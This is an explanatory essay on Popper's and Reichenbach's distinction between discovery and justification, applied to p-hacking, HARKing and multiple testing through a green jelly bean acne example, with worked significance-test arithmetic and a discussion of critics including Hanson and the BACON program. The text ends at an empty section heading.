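# Discovery and Justification: Popper's Distinction and the Choice of Statistical Hypotheses

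## What is the problem, and which statistical ideas does it need?

In the 1930s, the philosophers Karl Popper and Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. The context of discovery is the actual psychological and historical process by which someone arrives at a hypothesis. The context of justification is the assessment, once someone has stated the hypothesis, of whether it is supported by logic and evidence that anyone can check. If this distinction is correct, how a researcher arrived at a hypothesis should not affect how strong the evidence for it is. That is hard to reconcile with modern statistics, where readers are often advised to trust a result less if the researcher picked it after looking through many.

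Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, discusses an example based on a comic by Randall Munroe. A researcher reports that people who ate green jelly beans had more acne than a control group, and concludes that jelly beans cause acne. The p-value, roughly a measure of how surprising the data would be if the jelly beans did nothing, is 0.009, well below the usual 0.05 cut-off. Readers do not know that the researcher also tested 19 other colours and found nothing. Suppose a colleague, the planner, chose green before seeing any data, tested only that colour, and happened to get exactly the same measurements as the original researcher, the searcher. Their papers report the same hypothesis, data and p-value. The problem is whether they also provide equally good evidence.

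One argument for treating the evidence as equal, whether a researcher planned to test green jelly beans or found green by searching through 20 colours, is that their effect on acne doesn't depend on who picked the colour or when, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The argument against is that someone who searches through 20 colours will quite often find a "significant" one even if no colour has any effect, so finding one shows little.

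### Motive, procedure and report

People who distrust the researcher may be objecting to the motive, the selection procedure or the report. The motive is what the researcher wanted, such as a publishable result. The selection procedure here was running 20 comparisons and picking the one that came out significant. The report is what the researcher told readers about that procedure.

A researcher's motive, the number of comparisons run, and the choice of which results to report can vary independently. Someone with shares in an acne-cream company may hope for a positive result and still run a single comparison chosen in advance. Software has no motive, but it can run 20 comparisons and print only the smallest p-value. A researcher who searched through all 20 colours, for whatever reason, can publish all 20 results.

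Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that searching damages evidence, while Rubin thinks that it doesn't change the error rate of the reported test. They agree more about motive. Rubin quotes Mayo as holding that a researcher's hopes and biases may influence the choice of test without affecting what the data show. Motive still matters indirectly, because it gives people a reason to search. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, note that researchers often select results because they are significant, but that a sponsor with a stake in finding no effect might prefer nonsignificant ones. Some empirical studies have found "nonsignificant" results more often in publications funded by such sponsors.

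Official advice has concentrated on what researchers report. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) set out the American Statistical Association's view that running several analyses and reporting only those with certain p-values makes the reported p-values "essentially uninterpretable". The association asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and every p-value they computed. Disclosure lets readers judge how much the search through hypotheses and analyses matters, although it does not undo that search.

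### The ideas behind a significance test

A statistical hypothesis is a mathematical statement about the distribution of data in a study, such as "the two means are equal". Researchers use it to test a substantive hypothesis, which is a claim about the world, such as "eating jelly beans causes acne". A researcher may be right to reject the hypothesis of equal means and still be wrong about jelly beans, because the group that ate green ones was older, the scoring was careless, or the dye caused the acne. Rubin stresses that the error rates of significance tests cover only random sampling error, so the chance of being wrong about the substantive hypothesis may be considerably greater.

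An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), adapted from the statistician Ronald Fisher, is enough to introduce the other terms. A student says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenters prepare five cups, tossing a fair coin for each one to decide the order, and she gets all five right.

The null hypothesis is the statistical hypothesis that the researcher sets up for possible rejection, usually that there is no effect. In this experiment, the null hypothesis is that the student is guessing, so each answer has a probability of 1/2 of being correct. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Five correct answers out of five is the most extreme possible result, so the p-value is 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.031. If she had got four right,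 the p-value would count the five ways of getting four right and the one way of getting five, making it 6/32, or about 0.19.

Greenland and colleagues insist on a stricter reading, in which a p-value assumes the null hypothesis and everything else in the statistical model, including that nobody selected the result for presentation because of its size. On this reading, the searcher's 0.009 rests on a false assumption, while the planner's does not. The searcher's p-value may therefore be small because of the selection, even if the null hypothesis is true.

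The significance level, α, is the cut-off for the p-value that a researcher fixes before seeing the data, by convention 0.05. If the p-value is at or below α, the result is significant and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. The Type I error rate is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. In the tea experiment, a researcher using α = 0.05 can reject only if all five answers are correct, which gives a Type I error rate of 0.031. Rejecting on four correct answers too would raise it to 0.19.

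A p-value is computed from one set of data, whereas α and the Type I error rate describe how a testing rule would perform over many repetitions. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace much of the confusion between them to the merging of two schools. Fisher used the p-value to weigh evidence in a particular case, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that would keep errors rare in the long run. Ordinary practice mixes the two, and someone who asks whether a search "changes the p-value" may be asking about the evidence in one case or about the long-run error rate.

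Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. Suppose the student has some talent and gets each cup right with probability 3/4. She then gets all five right with probability (3/4)⁵, about 0.24. A five-cup test would miss a talent of that size about three times in four, so a nonsignificant result would be poor evidence that she was guessing.

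The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. It is not the probability of the hypothesis itself, as the everyday meaning of the word suggests. Five correct answers have a probability of 0.031 if the student is guessing and 0.24 if she has the talent, so the data favour talent by a ratio of about 7.6. Unlike the p-value, a likelihood does not depend on results that could have happened but did not. For four correct answers, for example, the p-value also includes the probability of five.

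A prior probability is how probable someone takes a hypothesis to be before seeing the data, and a posterior probability is how probable they take it to be afterwards. Bayesian statistics uses the likelihoods to calculate the posterior from the prior. If the prior probability of talent is 1/3, the prior odds are 1 to 2. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 7.6 gives posterior odds of 3.8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.79. If only one student in a hundred has the talent, the same five cups give a posterior probability of only 0.07.

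The p-value was 0.031 with either prior, but the probability that the student is guessing was 0.21 with one and 0.93 with the other, so the p-value cannot be that probability. Lytsy and colleagues list reading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses among the common errors in their review of 55 studies, whose more than 15,000 participants included researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology.

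### What a search does to the chance of error

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one rejection among several tests when all their null hypotheses are true. For independent tests it takes three steps to work out. A single test at level α avoids a false rejection with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply, so k tests all avoid one with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability that at least one of them goes wrong is whatever remains:

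$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

With α = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 for two tests, nearly double the rate for one, and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.642, for 20 tests. So if no colour of jelly bean has any effect, and each comparison uses its own participants, somebody who tests all 20 colours will find at least one significant colour almost two times in three. Exactly one significant colour, which is what the searcher found, is the most probable outcome and has a probability of about 38%.

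The searcher's p-value was 0.009, well below 0.05. If we put 0.009 in place of α in the same formula, the probability that at least one of 20 independent tests produces a p-value that small by chance is about 0.165. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides α by the number of tests. Each colour would then need a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less, and green's is too large.

If the tests are dependent, their probabilities no longer multiply, so these figures change. Suppose all 20 groups share one control group, and the people in it happen to have unusually clear skin. Many colours will then look harmful at once. False rejections cluster in a few unlucky studies, more studies have none, and the chance of at least one drops below 0.642. Rubin therefore treats the formula as an upper bound for positively correlated tests.

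For some searches the bound is far too high. In another of Rubin's examples, a researcher compares two groups and gets p = 0.061, then removes one outlier, tests again and gets p = 0.032. Rubin puts the familywise rate for the pair at 0.098, the figure for independent tests, and says that this is for simplicity. But the two tests share all but one of their 328 participants and will nearly always give the same result, so the true rate should be much nearer 0.05. Negative dependence between tests can instead push the rate above the figure for independent tests. Suppose a researcher runs a one-sided test for an increase at 0.05 and, if it is not significant, a one-sided test for a decrease at 0.05 on the same data. The two tests can never both reject, so their probabilities add up to 0.10, slightly more than the formula gives.

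Mayo and Rubin accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether the familywise error rate or the single test's 0.05 is the right rate for a paper that makes a claim only about green jelly beans.

### p-hacking, HARKing and preregistration

*p-hacking* is running several analyses and reporting only those with the desired result, without saying so or correcting for it. The searcher did this with colours. Other ways include dropping outliers selectively, switching to a different outcome measure, and checking the data repeatedly and stopping collection once the result is significant. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) compiles 12 such strategies and gives the usual definition, which defines p-hacking by the aim of making a nonsignificant result significant. Rubin puts more weight on conduct, meaning several tests, selective reporting and no correction. The difference matters for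 someone who innocently lets software pick the smallest of 20 p-values and publishes it. That person did not have this aim, but followed the same procedure and reported the result in the same way as the searcher.

*HARKing* stands for hypothesizing after the results are known. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come first. It need not involve searching through many tests. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, imagines a researcher who expects that expressing prejudice raises self-esteem. She asks some participants to describe their negative feelings about immigrants and others their positive feelings, and finds lower self-esteem in the negative group. She then writes a paper that presents this result as her prediction and never mentions her original idea. She ran one experiment and made one comparison, but misreported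 the order of events. In six surveys that Rubin collected, 27% to 58% of researchers admitted to doing something of the kind at least once.

In *preregistration*, researchers make a dated public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. If the planner had registered the comparison for green jelly beans, readers could tell the two papers apart. Researchers who preregister can still run unplanned tests and propose new hypotheses afterwards, and readers can use the record to identify them.

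### The genetic fallacy

Someone who judges a claim by its source instead of its content commits what logicians call the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s and reports that it originally meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with its history, which some writers described as confusing justification with discovery. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether the belief came from seeing the cat, imagining it or a blow to the head. A politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would not elect her otherwise may still be right.

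Yet the source of a belief can be evidence about it. If a person with good eyesight saw the cat from a few feet away in daylight, the cat is very probably there, because beliefs formed that way are almost always true. An online essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. People cannot evaluate the whole tree of possible games, but they trust the machine's move because they understand how its program searches.

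Klement adds that arguing from a belief's source works much better in favour of the belief than against it. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from one takes away a reason for holding it, but gives no reason to believe the opposite. A belief's source is a reason to think it false only if that source is wrong more often than right, and few sources are that unreliable. So the mere fact that the searcher's 19 unreported tests were part of how the hypothesis arose does not show that green jelly beans are harmless. At most, the search removes some of the support that the p-value seemed to provide.

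How much it removes ought to depend on what other evidence there is. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that the psychological origins of religious belief would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible direct evidence for the existence of God, but are relevant without it. The searcher's measurements are direct evidence too, but they are less conclusive than seeing the cat. Someone who gets a good look at the cat knows where it is and doesn't need to ask who first mentioned it. A sample of 328 people leaves open whether chance produced the difference, and as long as that is open, the origin of the hypothesis may still be worth knowing.

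## What did Popper and Reichenbach separate, and why?

Popper held that the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is any good, and Reichenbach wanted philosophers to leave the study of how hypotheses arise to psychologists. The idea is older than both of them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant borrowed from lawyers a distinction between questions of fact and questions of right. It is a fact that people think in terms of causes, but whether they are entitled to do so is a question of right, which a history of how they came to think that way does not answer. The astronomer John Herschel wrote in 1830 that scientists need not be fussy about how they arrive at a general law, provided they verify it carefully afterwards. His friend William Whewell also thought that discovery required happy guesses, which scientists then had to check against the facts. But Whewell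 based his account of scientific method on a long history of discoveries and did not want to set that history aside.

In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege warned against mistaking a description of how a thought enters someone's mind for a proof that the thought is true. He was criticizing psychologism, which treats questions of logic or validity as questions about how people think. Someone who defends a rule of logic by saying that everybody reasons that way makes this mistake. Suppose everybody inferred from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" that it rained. The inference would still be invalid, because someone may have washed the street.

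### Popper's case against psychologism

Popper was teaching in a Viennese secondary school when *Logik der Forschung* came out in 1934. The English version, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, followed in 1959. In its first chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, a section of about two pages called "Elimination of Psychologism" says that discovery has no logic, which makes the book's English title a little misleading.

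Popper divides a scientist's work into putting forward theories and testing them. Conceiving a theory, he writes, seems to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". Logicians ask whether a statement is testable, whether it follows from other statements and whether it contradicts them. Once someone has formulated a theory, they can answer these questions by examining the statements, without knowing where the theory came from. Logic also cannot explain how a new idea occurs to somebody, whether it is a melody, a dramatic conflict or a scientific theory. That is a matter for empirical psychology. Popper borrows Kant's terms for this distinction, assigning questions of fact to psychology and questions of right to the logic of knowledge.

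Popper then considers an objection from some philosophers, who thought that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, should produce a "rational reconstruction" (an orderly version with the logic filled in) of the steps that led a scientist to a discovery. He refuses to reconstruct whatever set off the inspiration, but he is willing to reconstruct the later tests through which people find out that it was a discovery. He thinks the result would be only a logical skeleton of the testing, not a record of anyone's thoughts.

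Popper counts scientists' criticism of their own ideas as testing. A scientist who has an idea, spots a flaw in it and drops it has tested it, even if nobody else ever hears of it. Popper's distinction is therefore between having an idea and checking it, rather than between private work and publication.

At the end of the section Popper adds an opinion, "for what it is worth", that there is no logical method of having new ideas. He says that every discovery contains "an irrational element" or a creative intuition, and cites Albert Einstein's remark that no logical path leads to the most general laws of physics. Popper says that his arguments for the separation don't depend on this opinion, though people often quote it as if they did. If someone found a reliable method for producing new theories, Popper would be wrong about irrationality, but scientists would still have to test the theories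 it produced.

### Why the separation goes with rejecting induction

Popper opposed the view that science consists largely of inductive inferences, which go from particular observations to general laws. If that view were right, the origin of a theory could also be its justification. For example, if a scientist had validly inferred from many white swans that all swans are white, telling others how she reached the law would give them a reason to believe it.

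Popper argues that no inference from observed cases to a general law is valid. However many white swans people have seen, the next one may be black. An inductivist therefore needs a principle of induction, a general statement that licenses the inference. This principle cannot be a truth of logic, because then inductive inferences would be deductions and there would be no problem to solve. It must therefore be a claim about the world that could be false. If people know it from experience, they must have inferred it from particular cases, which requires a second principle of induction, which requires a third, and so on without end. Kant tried to avoid this regress by holding that people know the principle independently of experience, but Popper thinks he failed. In Popper's view, concluding only that the law is probable doesn't help, because that inference also needs a principle to license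 it.

Popper replaces induction with deductive testing. Scientists take a theory, add other statements they already accept, and deduce a prediction. If the prediction turns out false, they have grounds to reject the theory. If it turns out true, the theory has survived for now. Popper calls a theory "corroborated" when it has passed severe tests and no better theory has replaced it, but he insists that this makes it neither true nor probable. Such a test uses the theory, the accepted statements and the results, but not how somebody arrived at the theory. If data can neither produce a theory by valid inference nor prove it afterwards, describing how the data led someone to the theory adds nothing to its support.

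Because Popper rejects induction, he can also answer the argument that a belief's source, such as good eyesight, can be evidence for it. The argument relies on induction, since it concludes that a source is probably right this time because it has usually been right so far, so Popper cannot accept it as a justification. His position is consistent, but a reader who thinks good eyesight is a reason to believe a witness accepts a kind of inference that Popper rejects, and needs some other argument for ignoring origins altogether.

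Popper returned to the subject in the 1950s, in a manuscript that he published much later as *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1983). There he calls the question of how people come by their theories fascinating but irrelevant to the theories' validity. Some scientists seem to get their best ideas when smoking, he says, and others by drinking coffee or whisky. Charles Darwin is supposed to have found the theory of natural selection while reading Thomas Malthus on population, but either man could be right and the other wrong.

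Popper applies the same rule to his own beliefs about psychology. He thought people hardly ever learn by induction and instead learn by guessing and correcting their mistakes, but he says this factual belief has no bearing on his logical doctrines. Even if psychologists showed that everyone reasons inductively, induction would be no more valid.

### Thoughts and theories

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, a lecture from the late 1960s, Popper gives the separation a more ambitious form by distinguishing three "worlds". World 1 contains physical objects, World 2 states of mind, and World 3 the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Belief belongs to World 2. He argues that scientific knowledge belongs to World 3, and that philosophers who studied what it is for a person to know something were studying the wrong thing.

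To show that World 3 is more than a collection of mental states, Popper asks his audience to imagine that all machines are destroyed, along with all memory of how to build and use them. Civilisation may recover, after much suffering, if the libraries survive and people can still learn from books, but if the libraries are destroyed too, it will not re-emerge for thousands of years. He also gives the example of logarithm tables calculated and printed by a computer. Nobody thought of the individual numbers, and most of them may never be read, but each is still correct or incorrect.

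Ordinary language tends not to distinguish thoughts from their contents. The statement that Kant influenced the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer is about something that happened in Brouwer's mind, but the statement that Brouwer's thought is incompatible with Bertrand Russell's is about a logical relation between two theories. Someone who knew nothing about either man could check that relation.

Popper thinks the worlds affect one another. Scientists make theories, and existing theories and problems influence what scientists think of next. He compares theories to birds' nests and spiders' webs, which a biologist can study either as structures or as things that animals build. He thinks biologists should study the structure first, because people can learn more about how a nest is built by studying the nest than they can learn about the nest by watching the bird. Similarly, he expects to learn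 more about research by studying theories and the arguments for and against them than by studying the psychology of researchers.

In the case of the green jelly beans, the searcher's wish for a significant result belongs to World 2. The hypothesis, the measurements and the p-value of 0.009 belong to World 3, and so do the 19 comparisons that the searcher left out of the paper. The result for purple jelly beans, like an unread logarithm, has content whether or not anyone reads it. Popper's separation therefore excludes the searcher's motive from the assessment, but it does not automatically exclude the other comparisons.

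Whether the other 19 comparisons belong in the assessment depends on how one describes them. They may be how the searcher arrived at green, which would make them part of discovery. They may also be tests of 19 other conjectures that failed, and Popper counts rejecting one's own ideas as testing. He was thinking of a simpler case, in which a scientist has an idea and then tests it with new experiments. In the jelly bean study, the researchers used the same measurements to arrive at the hypothesis and to test it.

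### Why bias was not supposed to matter much

Popper did not expect scientists to be impartial. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces, he says that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", not from individual scientists trying to be objective. A scientist may present a theory fully convinced that it is unassailable, but competitors will take it as a challenge.

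In the same book Popper imagines Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing careful papers based on experiment. Popper denies that Crusoe would be doing science in the full sense, even if his results agreed with everyone else's. However honest Crusoe is, he has nobody to check his work or correct the prejudices that his own history has given him.

The reason is that bias affects which theories people propose and how stubbornly they defend them, but not what the theories imply. Other people, with different biases, can work out the implications and check them. A biased scientist may waste everyone's time for a while without doing lasting harm. NPTEL's *Views of Karl Popper*, a set of course notes, says that science is objective because it is public, and public because others can test its claims.

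This works only if others can test the claims and have a reason to do so. Jarvie (2023) suggests reading the rules of method in Popper's first book, which Popper called conventions, as the social institutions of the later book. On that reading, scientific objectivity depends on arrangements such as journals that print criticism, and it can fail when those arrangements fail, even if the logic is good.

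Someone who distrusts the searcher can give green jelly beans to a new group of people and see whether they get more acne, without knowing anything about the searcher's hopes or the other 19 colours. Popper's confidence in public criticism seems reasonable here, since a chance result will probably not survive several such repetitions. But those repetitions may take years, and a reader who has only one paper must decide now how strong its evidence is. That reader cannot criticise 19 comparisons that nobody has shown them. Popper also wanted tests to be sincere attempts to refute a theory, which seems to make the tester's attitude matter again.

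### Reichenbach's rational reconstruction

Hans Reichenbach led a group of philosophers and scientists in Berlin and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, founded the journal *Erkenntnis* and edited it with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. After the Nazis drove Reichenbach out of Germany, he published his first major book in English, *Experience and Prediction* (1938). In the opening pages, he tries to say what epistemology is about and how it differs from the other subjects that study science.

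Reichenbach first sets aside facts about scientists that are not part of their science. A sociologist might report that astronomers build observatories with telescopes to watch the stars, and that astronomers are often musical. The connection between telescopes and stars is part of astronomy, but astronomers' musical talent is not.

Psychology is harder to set aside, because psychologists also study the reasoning that leads to a theory. Reichenbach answers that real thinking is too untidy to base a theory of knowledge on, because it is vague, fluctuates, and skips steps that a complete argument would need. No account can be logically complete and also match what goes on in a scientist's head. He concludes that epistemologists should study a substitute, which he calls a rational reconstruction, a term borrowed from Carnap. It starts and ends where the real thinking did, but replaces the steps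 in between with ones that the philosopher can lay out and examine.

He compares this to the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it in public. He introduces the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to mark that difference. He adds that even a published paper only approximates the context of justification, because scientists use abbreviations and tolerate small inaccuracies.

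Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, illustrates rational reconstruction with Einstein. He took seven years to get from his first reconsideration of gravity to general relativity, partly because he struggled to free himself from older ideas of space and time. A rational reconstruction would set out the evidence for relativity and could leave out the detours.

Reichenbach gives epistemology three tasks. The descriptive task is to produce the reconstruction. The critical task is to judge whether the reasoning in it is valid and reliable. The advisory task concerns choices that are not a matter of truth, such as which units of measurement to use. Philosophers can recommend an option or just list the options and what each would commit the scientist to.

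Most later writers put the judging of theories inside the context of justification. Aufrecht argues that Reichenbach used the term for the tidied-up argument, which the philosopher then judges. The position of the terms in the text supports this reading, since Reichenbach introduces the contexts of discovery and justification while discussing the descriptive task and drops them when he moves on to the critical one. He also says that a reconstruction must stay close to the original thinking and may contain steps that nobody can justify. Aufrecht admits that the finding is somewhat anticlimactic, since on either reading philosophers judge the reconstructed argument and ignore the actual thinking.

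Still, Reichenbach's requirement that a reconstruction stay close to the original reasoning matters for the searcher, but it does not specify where that reasoning begins. If the reasoning began with the measurements for all 20 colours, picking the smallest p-value was a step in the argument, and a faithful reconstruction has to include it. If it began with the measurements for green alone, the reconstruction can leave out the other colours.

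The public side of justification mattered to Reichenbach as much as to Popper. Richardson (2006), in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, points out that Reichenbach gives epistemology the job of *constructing* the context of justification. Scientists need a shared, precise language to check one another's claims, and philosophers are supposed to help provide it. Richardson connects this with Reichenbach's frequent use of the word "control", which in German mainly suggests checking. For example, when an engineer sees an unexpected rise in the current through a vacuum tube, he inspects his wires and batteries and then tries a tube whose behaviour he already knows.

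Reichenbach may also have had political reasons for separating discovery from justification. Aufrecht reports the historian Don Howard's view that Reichenbach was answering Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle who argued that evidence alone never settles which theory to accept, so political values inevitably play a part. Howard also sees the distinction as a defence against the Nazi charge of "Jewish science", since the charge is irrelevant if a theory's merits don't depend on who thought of it. This is an interpretation, as Reichenbach does not name Neurath in the passage, but it fits what was happening around him.

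### Who said what first

In *Logik der Forschung* (dated 1935 but published in late 1934), Popper distinguishes questions of fact (*Tatsachenfragen*) from questions of validity (*Geltungsfragen*). He did not coin the phrases "context of discovery" and "context of justification", although people often credit him with them. The 1959 English edition has "justification or validity" where the German refers only to validity. "Justification" is an awkward word for what Popper had in mind, because in *Realism and the Aim of Science* he denies that anyone can give positive reasons for believing a theory, and offers only critical reasons for preferring it to its rivals.

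Reichenbach published the distinction three years before *Experience and Prediction*, in a short letter to *Erkenntnis*, "Zur Induktionsmaschine" ("On the Induction Machine"). In the wording quoted by Schiemann (2003) in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, Reichenbach contrasts the procedure a researcher uses to find new theories with the procedure by which the researcher "makes his theories public". According to Aufrecht, he explained very little and referred readers to his forthcoming book. Popper's note on inductive logic and the probability of hypotheses, *"Induktionslogik" und "Hypothesenwahrscheinlichkeit"* (1935), ends on the page where the letter begins. Aufrecht adds that the two men were corresponding about these ideas at the time, so some overlap is unsurprising.

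### An inductivist and an anti-inductivist

Popper and Reichenbach agreed on little else. In his first chapter, Popper quotes Reichenbach as the leading defender of induction. Reichenbach feared that without it scientists could no longer tell their theories from "the fanciful and arbitrary creations of the poet's mind". Reichenbach (1935) reviewed Popper's book in *Über Induktion und Wahrscheinlichkeit*. In the English translation, *Induction and probability* (1978), he traces the book's "defects" to a failure to think through how the concepts of logic apply to real problems.

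Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction reliable, but he defended it with an argument that Schiemann (2006), in *Inductive Justification and Discovery*, compares to Pascal's wager. If the world is regular enough to predict, induction will succeed in the long run, while other methods may or may not. If it isn't, no method will succeed except by luck. Someone who wants to predict the future therefore has nothing to lose by using induction. The argument makes induction a sensible policy without showing that it will work, so it avoids Popper's regress instead of stopping it. Schiemann notes that it also assumes that the aim of science is prediction.

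Reichenbach accepted induction, so he could not be as dismissive of discovery as Popper was, and he wavered about it. In the 1935 letter he wrote that discovery can hardly be made rational, but in his review of Popper the same year he said that the construction of hypotheses ought to be made rational. In *Experience and Prediction* he suggested that scientists' talk of inspiration is a "superstructure of images and wishes", and that underneath it they follow the principle of induction to a surprising degree. By 1951 he was saying that no one could use logical rules to build a "discovery machine", and that scientists guess their theories and present a theory once they see that the facts make it probable.

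Popper and Reichenbach would both disregard the searcher's wish for a significant result. Popper would do so because he thinks that how someone arrives at a hypothesis never supports it. For Reichenbach, support consists of an idealised chain of inductive reasoning from the data to the theory, which may closely resemble the scientist's actual reasoning. Reichenbach can therefore reject psychology as a guide to validity and still care a great deal about how the data led to the hypothesis.

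Reichenbach's view of probability gives him another reason to care how a hypothesis was found. Galavotti (2011) describes his inductivism as resting on a frequency notion, on which a probability is roughly how often something happens in a long series. Reichenbach extended this to theories, so that the probability of a theory depends on how often theories of the same kind turn out to be true. The searcher's hypothesis belongs to the class of hypotheses with a p-value of 0.009, and also to the class of hypotheses picked because they had the smallest of 20 p-values. The proportion of true hypotheses may differ between the two classes, for example if people who plan a single test tend to start with a more plausible idea than people who try every colour. Reichenbach would then have to choose a class before he could say how probable it is that green jelly beans cause acne, and one of the classes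 is defined by how the hypothesis was found.

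## Does the separation hold up against its critics?

On Reichenbach's view of probability, how somebody found a hypothesis can help determine how probable it is. This seems to violate his own separation of discovery from justification. Whether it does depends on which separation is meant, because philosophers have drawn several distinctions with these two terms, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

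### Several distinctions under one name

In a 1987 paper, the philosopher of science Paul Hoyningen-Huene found seven versions of the distinction between discovery and justification in the literature. Most of the debate concerns four of them. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, calls his paper the most authoritative on the subject.

In one version of the distinction, discovery and justification are successive steps, in which a scientist has an idea and then tests it. A second version is about method. Logic is enough to assess a theory, but only empirical research, such as psychology, can explain how someone came up with it. A third version divides the work between disciplines, with philosophers studying justification and historians, psychologists and sociologists studying discovery. In a fourth version, discovery and justification are two kinds of question about any claim. Thomas Sturm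 and Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Aufrecht quotes, describe the factual question as how someone came to accept the claim, and the normative question as whether the claim is justified.

Suppose a historian finds that a chemist was testing her idea while she was still forming it. Her discovery and justification overlapped, but it still makes sense to ask both how she reached the idea and whether it is justified. As Schiemann points out, people can ask at every stage of an idea's development whether it is valid.

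In 2006 Hoyningen-Huene proposed keeping only the distinction between the two kinds of question, which, as far as he knew, nobody had ever attacked. The distinction is hard to deny, but it establishes little, because the answer to one question can still bear on the other. "Who built this bridge?" and "Will it hold a lorry?" are different questions, but a driver who hears that the builder's last three bridges collapsed will probably take another road. Hoyningen-Huene allows for this, since he thinks that once people have separated the questions, they can argue about whether a claim's history matters to its evaluation.

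Popper not only separated discovery from justification but also held that how a hypothesis was found never matters to its justification. A researcher who searches data for a hypothesis needs this second claim, and most of the famous objections to the separation are not objections to it.

### Reasons and methods before the test

In the 1950s the philosopher N. R. Hanson argued that scientists have reasons for suggesting a hypothesis as well as reasons for accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes the pattern of reasoning he had in mind, called abduction. When a scientist finds something surprising that would not be surprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, the scientist has good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. Hanson's best-known example was Johannes Kepler's discovery that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse.

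Scholars now widely agree that Kepler did not reason as Hanson described. The pattern also admits too many hypotheses. If people who eat jelly beans have a surprising amount of acne, the acne would be unsurprising if jelly beans caused it, or if most of the people who eat them were teenagers. Nor does the pattern explain how anybody thinks of a hypothesis, though Hanson did not mean it to. Aufrecht notes that Hanson called Newton's thoughts while puzzling out the law of gravitation "irrelevant", and that he wanted to know what makes an untested hypothesis worth investigating once somebody has thought of it. A follower of Popper can accept nearly all of this, because someone who is deciding whether an idea deserves more work is already examining it, and Popper separated examining ideas from having them.

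Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, wanted to explain how people have new ideas. He treated discovery as a search through possible solutions to a problem. Chess players cannot look at every possible arrangement of the pieces, so they use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find good moves quickly. Simon thought scientists do something similar, and he and his colleagues wrote programs to imitate them. One of these, BACON, rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to orbit.

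In outline, the program looks for a combination of D and P that is the same for every planet. When two quantities rise together, it tries dividing one by the other, and when one rises as the other falls, it tries multiplying them. Planets with a larger D also have a larger P, so it tries D/P. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets

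$$\frac{D}{P}\times\frac{D^2}{P}=\frac{D^3}{P^2}$$

If D is the distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance and P is the orbital period in years, Jupiter has a D of 5.20 and a P of 11.86, so D³/P² is 140.6/140.7, or almost exactly 1. The ratio is 1 for the Earth by definition and the same for the other planets, so the law the program has found is that D³/P² is constant.

Zytkow and Simon concluded that in computer discovery systems the steps that produce a result also justify it, so philosophers no longer have reason to leave discovery to psychologists and historians. Their conclusion is reasonable for Kepler's law, because the program stops when D³/P² is constant, and that constancy is also the evidence for the law. But the programmers had already supplied the measurements and chosen the two variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a limitation of the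 early programs, which also designed no experiments or instruments. Researchers later used computational methods to produce publishable results in astronomy and cancer research.

Popper could easily have accepted BACON, since he said his separation did not depend on discovery being irrational. The philosopher Larry Laudan also thought heuristics were no business of philosophers. He compared theories to manufactured objects, such as clay pots and vitamin pills, and pointed out that nobody asks philosophers how people make those. *The good old discovery-justification distinction* (García and Ilcic, 2024) reports that the philosopher Kevin Kelly used the same comparison to argue that the making of theories does matter to philosophy.

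The separation depends little on who studies discovery and who studies justification. Hanson and Simon gave good reasons to think that people can analyse discovery, but this does not show that anyone assessing Kepler's law needs to know whether Kepler or a program found it, since they can recalculate D³/P² themselves. However, the number of formulas the program tried might matter, because there are only a few planets and a long enough list of formulas will contain one that fits them by luck.

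### What the history of science shows

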